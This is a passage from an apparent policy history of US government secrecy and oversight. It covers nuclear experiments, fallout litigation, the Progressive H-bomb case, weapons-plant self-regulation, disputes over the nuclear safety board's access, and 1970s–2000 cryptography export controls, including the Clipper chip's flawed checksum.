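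An ethical reform then made the secrecy worse. In the same month, the commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, required that human experiments offer some hope of benefit to the patient and that two doctors certify in writing that the patient had understood and agreed. The commission would declassify past experiments only if they had met these conditions. None of the seventeen plutonium injections given before Wilson's letters had met them, so all seventeen stayed secret. In 1950 scientists compiled the results in a report that became the basis for plutonium safety procedures, but the public could not see it until 1971.

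The commission said publicly that it kept secrets only for security, but in April 1949 staff from its public relations and insurance branches were still reviewing medical reports before release. Judge Maris warned in the *Reynolds* case in 1951 that officials might go from protecting secrets to hiding embarrassing information, and by then the commission had been hiding such information for four years.

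The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments also found, in the government's favor, that officials rarely classified the existence of a human experiment after about 1950, and that some of those who wrote the 1947 rules may have sincerely believed public hostility would endanger security by threatening the weapons program. But by that reasoning, the exemption would cover any fact that might turn voters against the program.

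Auditors were little better able than the public to check the Commission. In late 1993 GAO reported thirteen secret, intentional releases of radiation by the government. The Departments of Energy and Defense later searched their own files and reported far more. The Department of Energy declassified about 7,000 documents for the Advisory Committee's inquiry.

### The sheep ranchers' lawsuit

In the spring of 1953 the commission carried out eleven nuclear tests in Nevada. Fallout from two of them, code-named Nancy and Harry, drifted over land where ranchers from around Cedar City, Utah, grazed their sheep. Of 11,710 animals in the area, 1,420 ewes and 2,970 new lambs died that spring and summer. The commission investigated and announced in January 1954 that radiation had not caused the deaths. The ranchers sued under the same liability law as the *Reynolds* widows.

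Judge Sherman Christensen ruled in 1956 that the government had been negligent because it had not warned the herders or found out where the sheep were. But he held that the ranchers had not proved fallout killed the animals. Nearly all the expert testimony was against them, and two of the three experts who had first blamed radiation had withdrawn that opinion.

In 1979 congressional committees held hearings on the tests' effects on people, for which agencies released classified files. The ranchers found signs of a cover-up about the sheep and went back to the same judge. In *Bulloch v. United States*, Christensen (1982) concluded that government representatives had deceived him at the first trial, and he ordered a new one.

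Scientists at the commission's Hanford site in Washington State fed radioactive iodine to pregnant ewes, and by 1952 they knew that some of the lambs were born dead, undersized or too weak to stand. A government veterinarian saw almost the same signs in Utah in 1953. According to the study that the commission gave the ranchers, the Utah sheep showed none of the damage seen at Hanford. That study mentioned the report on the lambs only in its footnotes.

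Christensen also found that officials had pressured witnesses. Bernard Trum, an Army veterinarian helping to prepare the defense, sent his colleague Robert Thompsett a "model" letter withdrawing Thompsett's view that radiation had contributed to the deaths. Thompsett signed it with minor changes. The ranchers' lawyer spoke to him before the trial, concluded that he had changed his mind, and never called him to testify, according to Deseret News' *Justice still eludes sheep ranchers* (1990). When the ranchers asked in writing whether any investigator had disagreed with the official report, the government answered that it knew of nobody who "now disagrees".

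The full federal appeals court in Denver reversed Christensen by five votes to two. In *Bulloch v. United States*, Judge Oliver Seth (1985) wrote that the ranchers had held the commission's files in 1956, could have questioned every veterinarian, and could have followed the footnotes to the Hanford results. He also accepted the experts' reason for rejecting the comparison, which was that the Hanford ewes had damaged thyroids and the Utah ewes did not. Even hiding evidence from an opponent was not "fraud on the court", he wrote, because the term covered only attempts to corrupt the judge or the judicial process itself. The ranchers had also alleged a cover-up at the first trial, then waited about 25 years to act.

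Judge Monroe McKay replied in dissent that the question was whether the government had tried to make the evidence harder to find. He argued that the trial judge was best placed to say whether anyone had misled him. Seth wrote that the Hanford work became public in 1953, while Christensen found that the complete lamb report came out in 1957, after the trial.

The litigation never settled what killed the sheep, because the second trial did not take place. It shows more about the commission's position in court. The agency had exploded the bombs, measured the fallout, investigated the deaths and helped prepare the defense, and in the 1950s few scientists outside its circle knew enough to contradict it. Judge Christensen had full power to award damages but lacked an independent expert. The 1979 hearings gave him reason to doubt the experts he had heard 23 years earlier.

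### The only court test of "born secret"

In 1979 the Department of Energy, which had taken over the commission's weapons work, went to court to stop a magazine article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had taken a few undergraduate science courses. Morland had no clearance and had spent six months figuring out how a hydrogen bomb works, using public sources and interviews that the department had permitted. In 1978 he had also gone through Representative Ronald Dellums, who sent the department questions about plutonium production on his behalf, and the department classified the questions.

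*The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, sent Morland's draft to the department for comment. Officials replied that it contained Restricted Data, and in March they asked a federal court to block its publication. They argued that the article would help other countries get thermonuclear weapons sooner, and that it did not matter whether Morland had done the work himself. This was a serious fear. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the bomb, supported the government, and even Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, believed that weapon designs should stay secret.

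Judge Robert Warren granted the ban in *United States v. Progressive*. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would infringe freedom of the press, but that wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war. He read classified statements in private, refused to let the lawyers cross-examine the experts, and turned down a proposal for an independent panel. Morland and his editors stayed away from the closed hearing because they would have had to sign secrecy agreements that could have silenced them. Their lawyers got clearances, but then could not tell their clients what they had heard.

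The information got out in other ways. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed government report on bomb design on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said that someone had declassified it by mistake, and Warren held that a mistake did not make it public. Scientists at a federal laboratory complained in a letter to a senator that the lawsuit had confirmed that Morland was broadly right. The department classified the letter too, but a student newspaper in Berkeley printed it in full. In September a paper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter in which Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer and hobbyist, set out what he had deduced about the bomb. The government then dropped the case, and the article appeared in November.

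The ban had lasted about six months. Because the case ended before the appeals court ruled, no higher court has decided whether the government may forbid people to publish nuclear information they worked out themselves. Warren had read the classified evidence and could have refused the ban, but he deferred to the government.

### What forced the breakup

Before the commission was abolished in 1975, its critics made the most progress on civilian reactors, where they could see much of the evidence. In 1971, in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission*, an appeals court held that the agency's rules on the environmental effects of new plants made a "mockery" of the National Environmental Policy Act, and sent the rules back for revision. At public hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the commission's own laboratories said they doubted that emergency cooling would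 work if a reactor lost its water.

Safety groups concluded that an agency could not police an industry it also promoted. Some members of the Joint Committee began to share this concern, and the committee stopped acting as one body. In 1973 the commission's new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, reorganized her staff without consulting the committee, whose members could not agree whether to object. The White House wanted a single agency for energy research, and the oil embargo later that year gave it another reason for change.

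President Ford signed the law abolishing the commission in October 1974. From January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed and inspected civilian reactors, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and weapons. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in August 1977, after the House had given another committee a share in overseeing civilian nuclear power. The weapons plants, where most of the evidence was still secret, stayed with the agency that ran them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no authority over them.

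## What happened at nuclear weapons plants that regulated themselves?

The breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission allowed something close to a controlled comparison between independent regulation and self-regulation. From 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulated civilian reactors and could shut them down. The weapons plants handled many of the same materials, but the agency that needed their output, which from 1977 was the Department of Energy, also wrote their safety rules. Private contractors ran the plants, and in 1987 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the department relied almost entirely on these contractors to identify safety problems at its production reactors.

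The Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had an outside regulator, but one of its reactors still partly melted down in March 1979. The public knew of the accident within hours, and a presidential commission published a critical report that October. People who lived near the weapons plants, by contrast, were still learning in the 1980s about releases from the 1940s and 1950s.

### The claim of exemption and *LEAF v. Hodel*

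The main hazardous waste law, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, covers federal sites. But it exempts activities and substances that fall under the Atomic Energy Act, except where the two laws can be applied consistently. The Department of Energy took this to exempt its weapons plants entirely, so it did not apply for waste permits or admit inspectors from the Environmental Protection Agency or the states to enforce the law.

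The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had used large amounts of mercury to process lithium for hydrogen bombs. In a secret 1977 report, staff estimated how much mercury had been lost. A local newspaper requested the report under the Freedom of Information Act, and in May 1983 the department acknowledged that about two million pounds of mercury had escaped or gone missing since 1950. Two environmental groups, the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation and the Natural Resources Defense Council, then sued.

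The Department of Energy argued that the waste law did not apply and that obeying it would expose classified information. While the suit was pending, the Department of Justice more cautiously advised that particular requirements might have to yield, for example if they forced the disclosure of Restricted Data or prevented work that the Atomic Energy Act authorized. That approach would have protected real secrets without exempting all of the waste from the law.

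In *Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation v. Hodel* (1984), Judge Robert Taylor rejected the blanket exemption and held that the waste law covered Y-12 wherever that law was consistent with the Atomic Energy Act. He also found that the plant had broken the clean water law by discharging pollutants without a permit.

The department kept contesting how far the ruling applied, especially to waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous. In *Sierra Club v. Department of Energy* (1990), a Colorado judge held that the waste law covered such material at the Rocky Flats plant near Denver. A year later, in *Sierra Club v. Department of Energy* (1991), he found that the department was storing it there without the required permit. In 1992 the Supreme Court limited enforcement by ruling that Ohio could not fine the department for past violations at its Fernald plant, because Congress had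 not clearly given up the government's immunity. Congress changed the waste law later that year so that states could collect such fines.

### What outsiders found at the plants

Fernald, near Cincinnati, processed uranium for the weapons program. Its official name was the Feed Materials Production Center, and some neighbors assumed it made animal feed. In late 1984 the department disclosed that the plant had leaked uranium dust and that uranium had contaminated three nearby wells. Officials had known about the wells since 1981. Residents sued the contractor, and the government paid $78 million to settle in 1989.

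At Hanford, in Washington State, local activists and journalists pressed for old records, and in 1986 the Department of Energy made about 19,000 pages public. The records showed, 36 years after the fact, that in December 1949 the site had deliberately released radioactive iodine over the surrounding country in a secret experiment now known as the Green Run. In the same period as the disclosure, GAO counted 39 active and at least 337 inactive disposal sites for low-level waste at Hanford, plus 35 for waste containing plutonium and similar elements.

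The Department of Energy's Rocky Flats plant made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. On June 6, 1989, FBI and Environmental Protection Agency agents searched it under a warrant for evidence of environmental crimes. The agencies had needed a criminal investigation to see inside the plant, even though the federal government owned it. The contractor, Rockwell, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental offenses and paid $18.5 million. Members of the grand jury had also wanted to charge individuals, including department employees, but prosecutors declined, and the judge kept part of the jurors' report sealed.

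By the early 2020s, according to GAO, the department estimated the future cost of cleaning up its sites at more than $500 billion. The estimate had risen even as the department spent billions of dollars a year on cleanup. Sick workers bear some of the remaining cost. A 2018 Washington law required officials to presume that work at Hanford had caused certain cancers and lung diseases. *Nuclear Weapons Waste Made Workers Sick* (Giordano and Block, 2026) reports that the department has spent nearly $12 million contesting claims and recommended approving none of the 102 new claims filed since 2023.

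### How much of this did self-regulation cause?

The comparison with civilian reactors is imperfect. Engineers built Hanford during the Second World War, three decades before the waste law, in what they believed was a race with Germany. Making plutonium for weapons is also dirtier than generating power, because it means dissolving spent fuel in acid, which leaves large volumes of radioactive liquid. A power reactor normally keeps nearly all its radioactive material sealed inside fuel rods. Much of the worst pollution happened before 1975, when civilian reactors did not have an independent regulator either.

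Commercial plants that did similar chemical work are a fairer comparison for the weapons plants, and some of them polluted badly even when licensed by a separate regulator. From 1966 to 1972, a private company reprocessed spent fuel at West Valley, New York, under a license from the Atomic Energy Commission, and taxpayers have been paying to clean up the high-level waste ever since. In 1979, a dam failure at a licensed uranium mill at Church Rock, New Mexico, released about 94 million gallons of acidic, radioactive water into a river.

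The evidence about delay is stronger, because a plant's age does not explain why its neighbors had to wait for information its managers already had. The department knew about Fernald's wells for three years before it told the public, and about Y-12's mercury for six. At both sites and at Hanford, disclosure came after outside pressure or shortly before it. Lawsuits were only part of the reason for change. The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 alarmed Congress about Hanford's N Reactor, which also used graphite and lacked a modern containment building, and the end of the Cold War made production seem less urgent.

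### The Navy's counterexample

Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the Department of Energy, designs and oversees the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. It works largely in secret and needs no license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, yet its reactors have run for thousands of reactor-years without a known reactor accident. In 1991, after allegations about its laboratories, GAO reviewed environmental, health and safety practices at the program's land sites and reported no significant deficiencies. GAO's witness described Naval Reactors to Congress as "a positive program" in the department.

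Admirers of self-regulation point first to the naval reactors program that Admiral Hyman Rickover built. One office is responsible for a reactor from design to disposal, and its representatives at shipyards and laboratories report directly to headquarters instead of to the local manager. The director serves an eight-year term, long enough to outlast most production deadlines. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* recommended the program to NASA as a model, partly because its managers sought out dissenting technical opinions.

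Naval Reactors also had an easier task, because it repeats a small family of designs while the weapons plants ran dozens of different processes. Its officers live close to the reactor, so a mistake would affect them too, and a serious accident could close foreign ports to American ships. By contrast, the people drinking from the wells at Fernald had no say in how the plant operated.

The Navy's program did receive some outside review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its expert advisory committee have reviewed new naval reactor designs, though their advice does not bind the Navy. GAO auditors also gained access and published their findings. Even so, much of the safety record comes from the program's own reports, and a single review of land sites could not establish what happened aboard ships.

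The Navy's record is good evidence that secret, self-regulated work can be safe. It is weaker evidence for allowing secrecy and self-regulation elsewhere, because Fernald's managers also assured the public that their plant was safe. Without outside access, nobody could have told from those assurances which program was safe.

### A safety board that could look but not order

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to oversee the weapons plants, but excluded Naval Reactors from its oversight. The president fills the board's five seats with the Senate's consent, and it has a staff of about 130. Because its technical staff hold clearances, the Energy Department cannot refuse them a document merely because it is classified. The energy secretary must give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary, as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety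 Board (2026) reminded the secretary in an April letter. The secretary may refuse access only to people who lack the right clearance or do not need the information for their duties.

The board cannot issue rules, fine anyone or stop work. Its main tool is to publish a formal recommendation, which the secretary must publicly accept or reject. For years the department formally rejected none, according to AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, although accepting a recommendation does not ensure that it is carried out. The department has since rejected a 2019 recommendation about protecting workers at the Savannah River tritium plant in South Carolina. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts the yield of nuclear weapons.

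In 2018 the Department of Energy issued an order that let it decide what information the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board could see. Congress responded by tightening the law, and the Government Accountability Office later found that the order had wrongly given the department a decision that belonged to the board. The department and the board signed an agreement on access in 2022.

On March 10, 2026, two senior officials sent the department's site managers a memo that revived much of the 2018 position. They told staff not to give the board draft safety standards or internal deliberations, and to withhold information whenever they thought a request might exceed the board's authority. The officials described the board as "an advisory agency" with no power to enforce or to direct operations. They also noted that the law excludes the safety of atomic weapons from the board's functions.

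The memo correctly states that the board can only advise, but that does not limit the board's access to information. The board has the stronger case on access. In the law, the sentence after the one on atomic weapons gives the board any weapons information it needs for its work, but the memo omits it. Congress had also confirmed the board's right to deliberative material after the earlier dispute. The department's strongest remaining argument is that some sites contain both defense nuclear buildings, which the board oversees, and buildings it does not oversee. Even at those sites, the law lets the board judge what information it needs.

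In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) told Congress that the Department of Energy had not denied it anything in the previous six months. A year later the board (2026) listed eight explicit denials and described its access problems as "the most significant in its history". The department had removed the board from regular safety calls and blacked out parts of reports from the Nevada test site. At the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart warheads, it refused to release the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety rules. The board also could not finish a review of the testers that protect warheads there from stray electrical energy. In November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported on the continuing dispute in Nevada.

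The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board lost its three-member quorum when its chair retired in January 2025, and Patricia Lee has been its only member since that October, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). The Spokesman-Review, citing GAO, reported that the board would lose its ability to issue formal recommendations after a full year without a quorum. The one-year mark passed in January 2026. Some Department of Energy officials have cited the lack of a quorum as a reason for not answering requests, though the duty to cooperate does not depend on it.

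The public also lost information in July 2026, when the board stopped publishing many of its routine site reports, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (2026). On October 28 a fire broke out at the Savannah River National Laboratory. The advocacy group SRS Watch (2026) reported that the fire released radioactive material and that the board had earlier warned of problems with fire suppression there.

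Meanwhile the department is rewriting the standards that the board is supposed to review. In August it announced that it had revised 46 directives for its laboratories and plants and canceled four others under an initiative called Project Velocity. It describes the change as a move from following procedures to judging results. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democratic appropriators objected that the changes remove standardized reporting of accidents and injuries. They asked the department's acting inspector general to investigate whether contractors had helped write the changes.

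### Reactors outside the civilian regulator

The Department of Energy now also oversees some civilian reactors. On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered it to authorize private companies' test reactors itself, with three to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4, 2026. Nuclear News' *The deadline arrives* (2026) describes the resulting Reactor Pilot Program. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission only consults on the program, NPR (2025) reported, and several of the reactors are being built outside the department's laboratories. Supporters want new sources of electricity, especially for AI data centers.

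The pilot program rests mainly on the department's authority over research reactors. A companion order issued the same day, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), relies directly on national security. It directed the Army to start running an Army-regulated reactor at a domestic base by September 2028, and the energy secretary to designate AI data centers at department sites as critical defense facilities where appropriate.

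To meet the July deadline, officials rewrote the department's reactor safety rules and shared them with the ten companies in the program but not with the public. Brumfiel (2026) obtained copies and disclosed this in January in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*. The new rules cut security requirements and weakened groundwater protections. NPR (2026) reported days later that the department had also exempted the reactors from environmental review.

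The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group long critical of the nuclear industry, accused the department of working "in the shadows". In February the department published the rules after NPR requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, and said it had recently finished making them available. Since it could release them within a month of the first report, there was evidently no security need to keep them from the public.

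The program met its target. The fourth test reactor reached criticality on July 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Learn more about Unleashing Commercial Nuclear Power in the United States*. A brief low-power test provides little evidence about safety over years of operation, so it cannot show whether the looser rules were adequate.

Results from the program can now support civilian licenses. In October the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a rule that lets commercial applicants reuse data from the Departments of Energy and Defense (Wilkinson, 2026, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*). This spares companies from repeating tests, but it also makes the commission depend more on work it did not oversee. The commission is also revising 47 of its regulations under another of the May 2025 orders. Current and former staff told Camacho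 (2026, *How NRC lost its independence*) that the commission was struggling to adapt to closer White House control.

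## Why did government control of cryptography weaken?

Control of cryptography was harder to enforce than nuclear secrecy because cryptography needs little more than mathematics and a computer, while bombs and reactors need materials and plants that the government owned or licensed. Governments and armies dominated cryptography for most of its history, but in the 1970s academics and companies began to develop strong methods of their own. By January 2000 the US government had given up most of its control over who could sell and publish these methods.

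Encryption is dual-use because the same program protects whatever anyone puts into it. It scrambles a message using a secret number, called a key, so that only someone with the right key can read it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, feared that strong encryption would spread to the people it listened to. A State Department official explained this concern in a statement quoted by appeals judges Fletcher, Bright and Nelson (1999) in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, and nobody seriously disputed it. But weak encryption also exposes a country's own banks and businesses. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, warned that foreign agents might tamper with commercial data enough to cause economic chaos, so too much secrecy about codes could itself harm security.

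### Secrecy orders on private inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government impose secrecy on inventors who have never worked for it. The Patent Office shows defense agencies the applications on sensitive subjects. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the commissioner of patents must order secrecy, and the inventor may not publish, sell or discuss the invention. An agency has to renew each order every year, except during a national emergency. The emergency President Truman declared in 1950 suspended these renewals until March 1979. For the last twenty years of that period, between 4,100 and 5,100 orders were in force at any time.

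In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by associate professor George Davida. Six months later the Patent Office wrote that he faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed how it worked to anyone but federal agents. According to Wallerstein, the letter included no reason, no end date and no indication of whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a secrecy order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. According to an internal NSA history quoted in Schneier on Security's *newly unclassified nsa document on cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), the agency's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, chose to "err on the side of national security" in the scrambler case.

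The inventors protested and newspapers took up both cases. The government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the scrambler's in October. No court or auditor took part in either decision. An inventor can sue for compensation, but such a suit does not test whether the invention should stay secret. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), a federal appeals court held that a judge could hear such a claim behind closed doors while the order stayed in force.

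The two cases are known because the inventors complained in public. In 2017 there were 5,784 secrecy orders in force. Most concern work done for the government, but inventors with no government connection have received about a dozen a year. Outsiders cannot tell how many of those orders were as poorly justified as Davida's.

### A warning letter and a voluntary review

Publication was a harder problem for the NSA than patents, because a researcher does not need anyone's permission to give a talk. In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, planned a symposium on new encryption methods. A member, Joseph Meyer, wrote to warn it that the talks might break the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. He gave only his home address, but he worked for the NSA. The society held the symposium anyway, and the government took no action. Faculty advisers presented some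 of their students' papers so that the universities' lawyers would defend the speakers. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

In 1980 Inman wrote to the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American basic research, that publishing the probable results of two proposed projects would seriously damage national security. The applicants were Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of the RSA encryption method. The foundation still approved Adleman's grant, but required him to agree to withhold any result that might need classifying for up to sixty days while officials reviewed it. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to those terms and negotiated others before he received his grant in 1981.

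The American Council on Education, which represents universities, formed a study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered requiring researchers to submit every cryptography paper to the NSA. It rejected the idea, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. Instead, it recommended letting authors choose whether to send their manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. An author who disagreed with the agency could appeal to a panel of five, but neither authors nor publishers had to follow its advice.

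Davida, a member of the group, wrote the only dissent. He argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge of real systems, and that a voluntary scheme could be a first step toward a compulsory one. The scheme stayed voluntary. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both objections with the authors. The agency still worried that someone might publish a single "blockbuster" paper without submitting it. The small number of objections could not rule this out, because submission was voluntary.

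The scheme worked as well as it did because the field was tiny and the reviewing agency was expert in the subject. Wallerstein counted a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, and he doubted that other sciences could copy the scheme.

The government also had reason to doubt that it could legally compel researchers to comply. In 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the president's science adviser that the export rules were unconstitutional when officials used them to require licenses for cryptographic ideas that private researchers had developed independently. In 1980 Davida and a Justice Department lawyer testified on the subject at House committee hearings titled *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*. The export rules nevertheless stayed in force for another two decades.

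### The munitions list and the closed courthouse

The Arms Export Control Act lets the president designate "defense articles" that nobody may export without a license. These make up the United States Munitions List, which in the 1990s included tanks, body armor, radar and any software able to keep information secret. An American company that wanted to sell a program with strong encryption abroad therefore needed a license from the State Department, which relied on the NSA's advice.

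An exporter who disagreed with the department had little recourse. In 1989 Congress added section 2778(h) to title 22 of the US Code, under which the designation of an item as a defense article "shall not be subject to judicial review". The Commerce Department controls less sensitive dual-use goods under a separate law, and Congress had also exempted those decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute that lets people challenge federal agencies in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 renewed that exemption in section 4821 of title 50, which also frees officials from the usual duty to consult the public before writing a rule. Export controls have since been applied to AI, including in a June 2026 order against Anthropic's models.

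Neither bar stops a plaintiff from arguing that the government has violated the Constitution. That left critics of the encryption controls with one promising claim, that a computer program is a form of speech.

### Three lawsuits over source code

In February 1994, an engineer named Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code, the form of a program that people write and read, for several encryption programs. The department replied that the book was not subject to export controls. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same source code, and the department said that the diskette was a munition.

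In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey dismissed Karn's argument that the decision to restrict the export of encryption code was arbitrary. Karn said that the bar on judicial review protected only the wording of the export control list, not each decision about what the list covered. Richey found that reading strained and worried that it would let every disappointed exporter sue. He was willing to assume that the First Amendment protected the code as speech, but held that the rule was aimed at what encryption does, not at ideas. The government therefore needed to show only that the rule served an important interest and was reasonably narrow.

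Karn's strongest argument was that people abroad could already get the same code from the internet, or buy the book and type it in, so controlling the diskette protected nothing. Richey answered that the president had made a policy judgment, and that even if the disagreement were about facts, it was "not one into which this Court can or will delve". He therefore accepted the claim of harm without testing it, as the Supreme Court had in *Reynolds*, although in Karn's case the evidence was public.

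At the end of 1996, President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. In January 1997, the appeals court sent Karn's case back for the lower court to reconsider. In *Decision in Karn Case*, Banisar (1997) of the Electronic Privacy Information Center regretted how little guidance the court gave, but called the decision partly good news because the court had not simply affirmed Judge Richey's ruling.

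Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit in California was more successful. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had noticed that the rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, common programs that reduce any input to a short fixed-length output. He wrote Snuffle, a program of under four printed pages that turned a hash function into an encryption method, partly to show that the distinction was absurd. The State Department told him that he needed a license to publish the program, the paper describing it and a set of instructions in English. After he sued, the department said that the paper had never needed a license.

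In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. If scientists must get a license before they publish, the Constitution requires clear limits on the official who grants it, a short deadline and a prompt hearing in court. But under the Commerce Department's rules, officials could refuse a license on broad grounds of security or foreign policy, no deadline applied once an application reached the president, and courts could not review the result. The bar on judicial review had defeated Karn's main claim, but in Bernstein's case it was one reason the court ruled against the whole licensing system.

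The government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would cause direct and immediate harm, as it had argued about the hydrogen bomb article in 1979. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented because he thought most people want encryption code for what it does and have no interest in discussing it, so exporting it is closer to shipping a machine than to making a speech. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules violated his own rights, but would not have struck them down for everyone.

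Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department allowed him to export a printed textbook chapter containing code but said that an electronic copy would need a license. In April 2000, a unanimous appeals court held in *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce* (Martin, 2000) that the Constitution protects source code. Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He accepted that security could outweigh free speech, but required the government to show that the harms were real and "not merely conjectural", a much stricter standard than Richey had applied.

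Neither plaintiff won a final judgment against the controls. The San Francisco court agreed to rehear Bernstein's case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion in September 1999 (Hug 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). The government loosened the rules before the rehearing, and both cases returned to the trial courts. In 2003 the trial judge ruled that Bernstein had no standing to challenge the new rules, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

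### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration had already tried to get around the problem by offering strong encryption for which the government would hold a spare key. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, designed mainly for telephones. The NSA had written the chip's encryption method, Skipjack, and classified it. The manufacturer would split each chip's permanent key in two, and two federal agencies would each store half. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both halves and decode the call.

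To decode a call, the government had to know which chip had encrypted it. Each transmission therefore began with a 128-bit block called the law enforcement access field, which contained the chip's serial number and the key for that conversation, both encrypted so that only the government could recover them. The receiving chip refused to decode the call unless this field was valid, which was supposed to stop people from using the encryption without giving the government access.

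In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype and found that the chip's check on the field police needed for wiretaps was too short. The checksum had only 16 bits, so a random 128-bit string had about one chance in 65,536 of passing. Blaze could feed random strings to his own device until it accepted one, then send that string in place of the real field. The other person's chip would decode the message normally, but police would find nothing useful in the field, so users could have strong encryption without the wiretap. The search took about 42 minutes on average with his equipment, which was too long for a telephone call but practical for email or stored files.

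The government had allowed some outside review. In 1993 it gave five independent cryptographers access to the encryption method, Skipjack. They published a report on the method saying they had found no significant weakness, and nobody has shown that they were wrong. The flaw was in the rules for using Skipjack, and Blaze found it because he had the device and could try to defeat it.

Blaze's work was only one reason the Clipper chip failed. Nearly all of the more than 300 public comments on the plan had opposed it, foreign customers did not want to buy telephones if the US government held a key to them, and few people ever used the chip.

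Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, for an independent study. Thirteen of the sixteen committee members received clearances and secret briefings. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) concluded that the country could debate encryption policy on an unclassified basis. Secret details mattered to particular operations but were not essential to understanding why the policy existed or how it should change. The finding is more credible because the briefed members had seen classified evidence and still rejected the argument, which officials had implied for years, that critics would think differently if they knew what the NSA knew. The committee recommended loosening controls step by step rather than ending them, and opposed any ban on encryption inside the United States.

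### What loosened the controls

The main change was a January 2000 rule that let companies export retail encryption products of any strength to most countries after a single government review. It also let people post publicly available source code online without a license if they told the government where it was. The government kept its controls on sales to a few hostile states and continued to scrutinize some sales to foreign governments more closely.

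The lawsuits explain part of this. The government changed its rules in 1996 and again in 2000 while appeals were pending, and each time it avoided a ruling. This fits Ashley Deeks's account of officials revising policies because a court may examine them. The new freedom to post source code was close to what Bernstein had asked for. But his legal argument did not extend to object code, which is what software companies sell, and the judges in his case had expressly declined to decide whether the Constitution protects it. The courts therefore cannot account for the larger concession on object code.

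Government control of cryptography probably weakened because of money. Industry groups warned that the controls would cost American firms tens of billions of dollars in sales. They had an interest in a high number, but the problem was real. For much of the 1990s, companies could easily export only programs with 40-bit keys, and in January 1997 a Berkeley graduate student used the university's computers to break one in three and a half hours. Customers abroad had no reason to accept such weak encryption. By 1999, more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to abolish most of the controls.

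The industry's complaint was hard to rebut because foreign firms also sold encryption. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Karn had made the same argument in 1995, but Richey had refused to consider it. Legislators were free to consider it, and they could see that the rules were shifting sales to foreign firms without keeping encryption from anyone.

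Experts outside government supplied the evidence that others relied on. Blaze discredited the administration's preferred alternative, and in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours. Officials had been treating 56 bits as a generous limit for exports. But experts had been publishing since the 1970s and had changed little until companies wanted the same thing. The most likely explanation is that outside experts made it possible to test the government's claims, and commercial pressure gave Congress and the White House a reason to act on the results.

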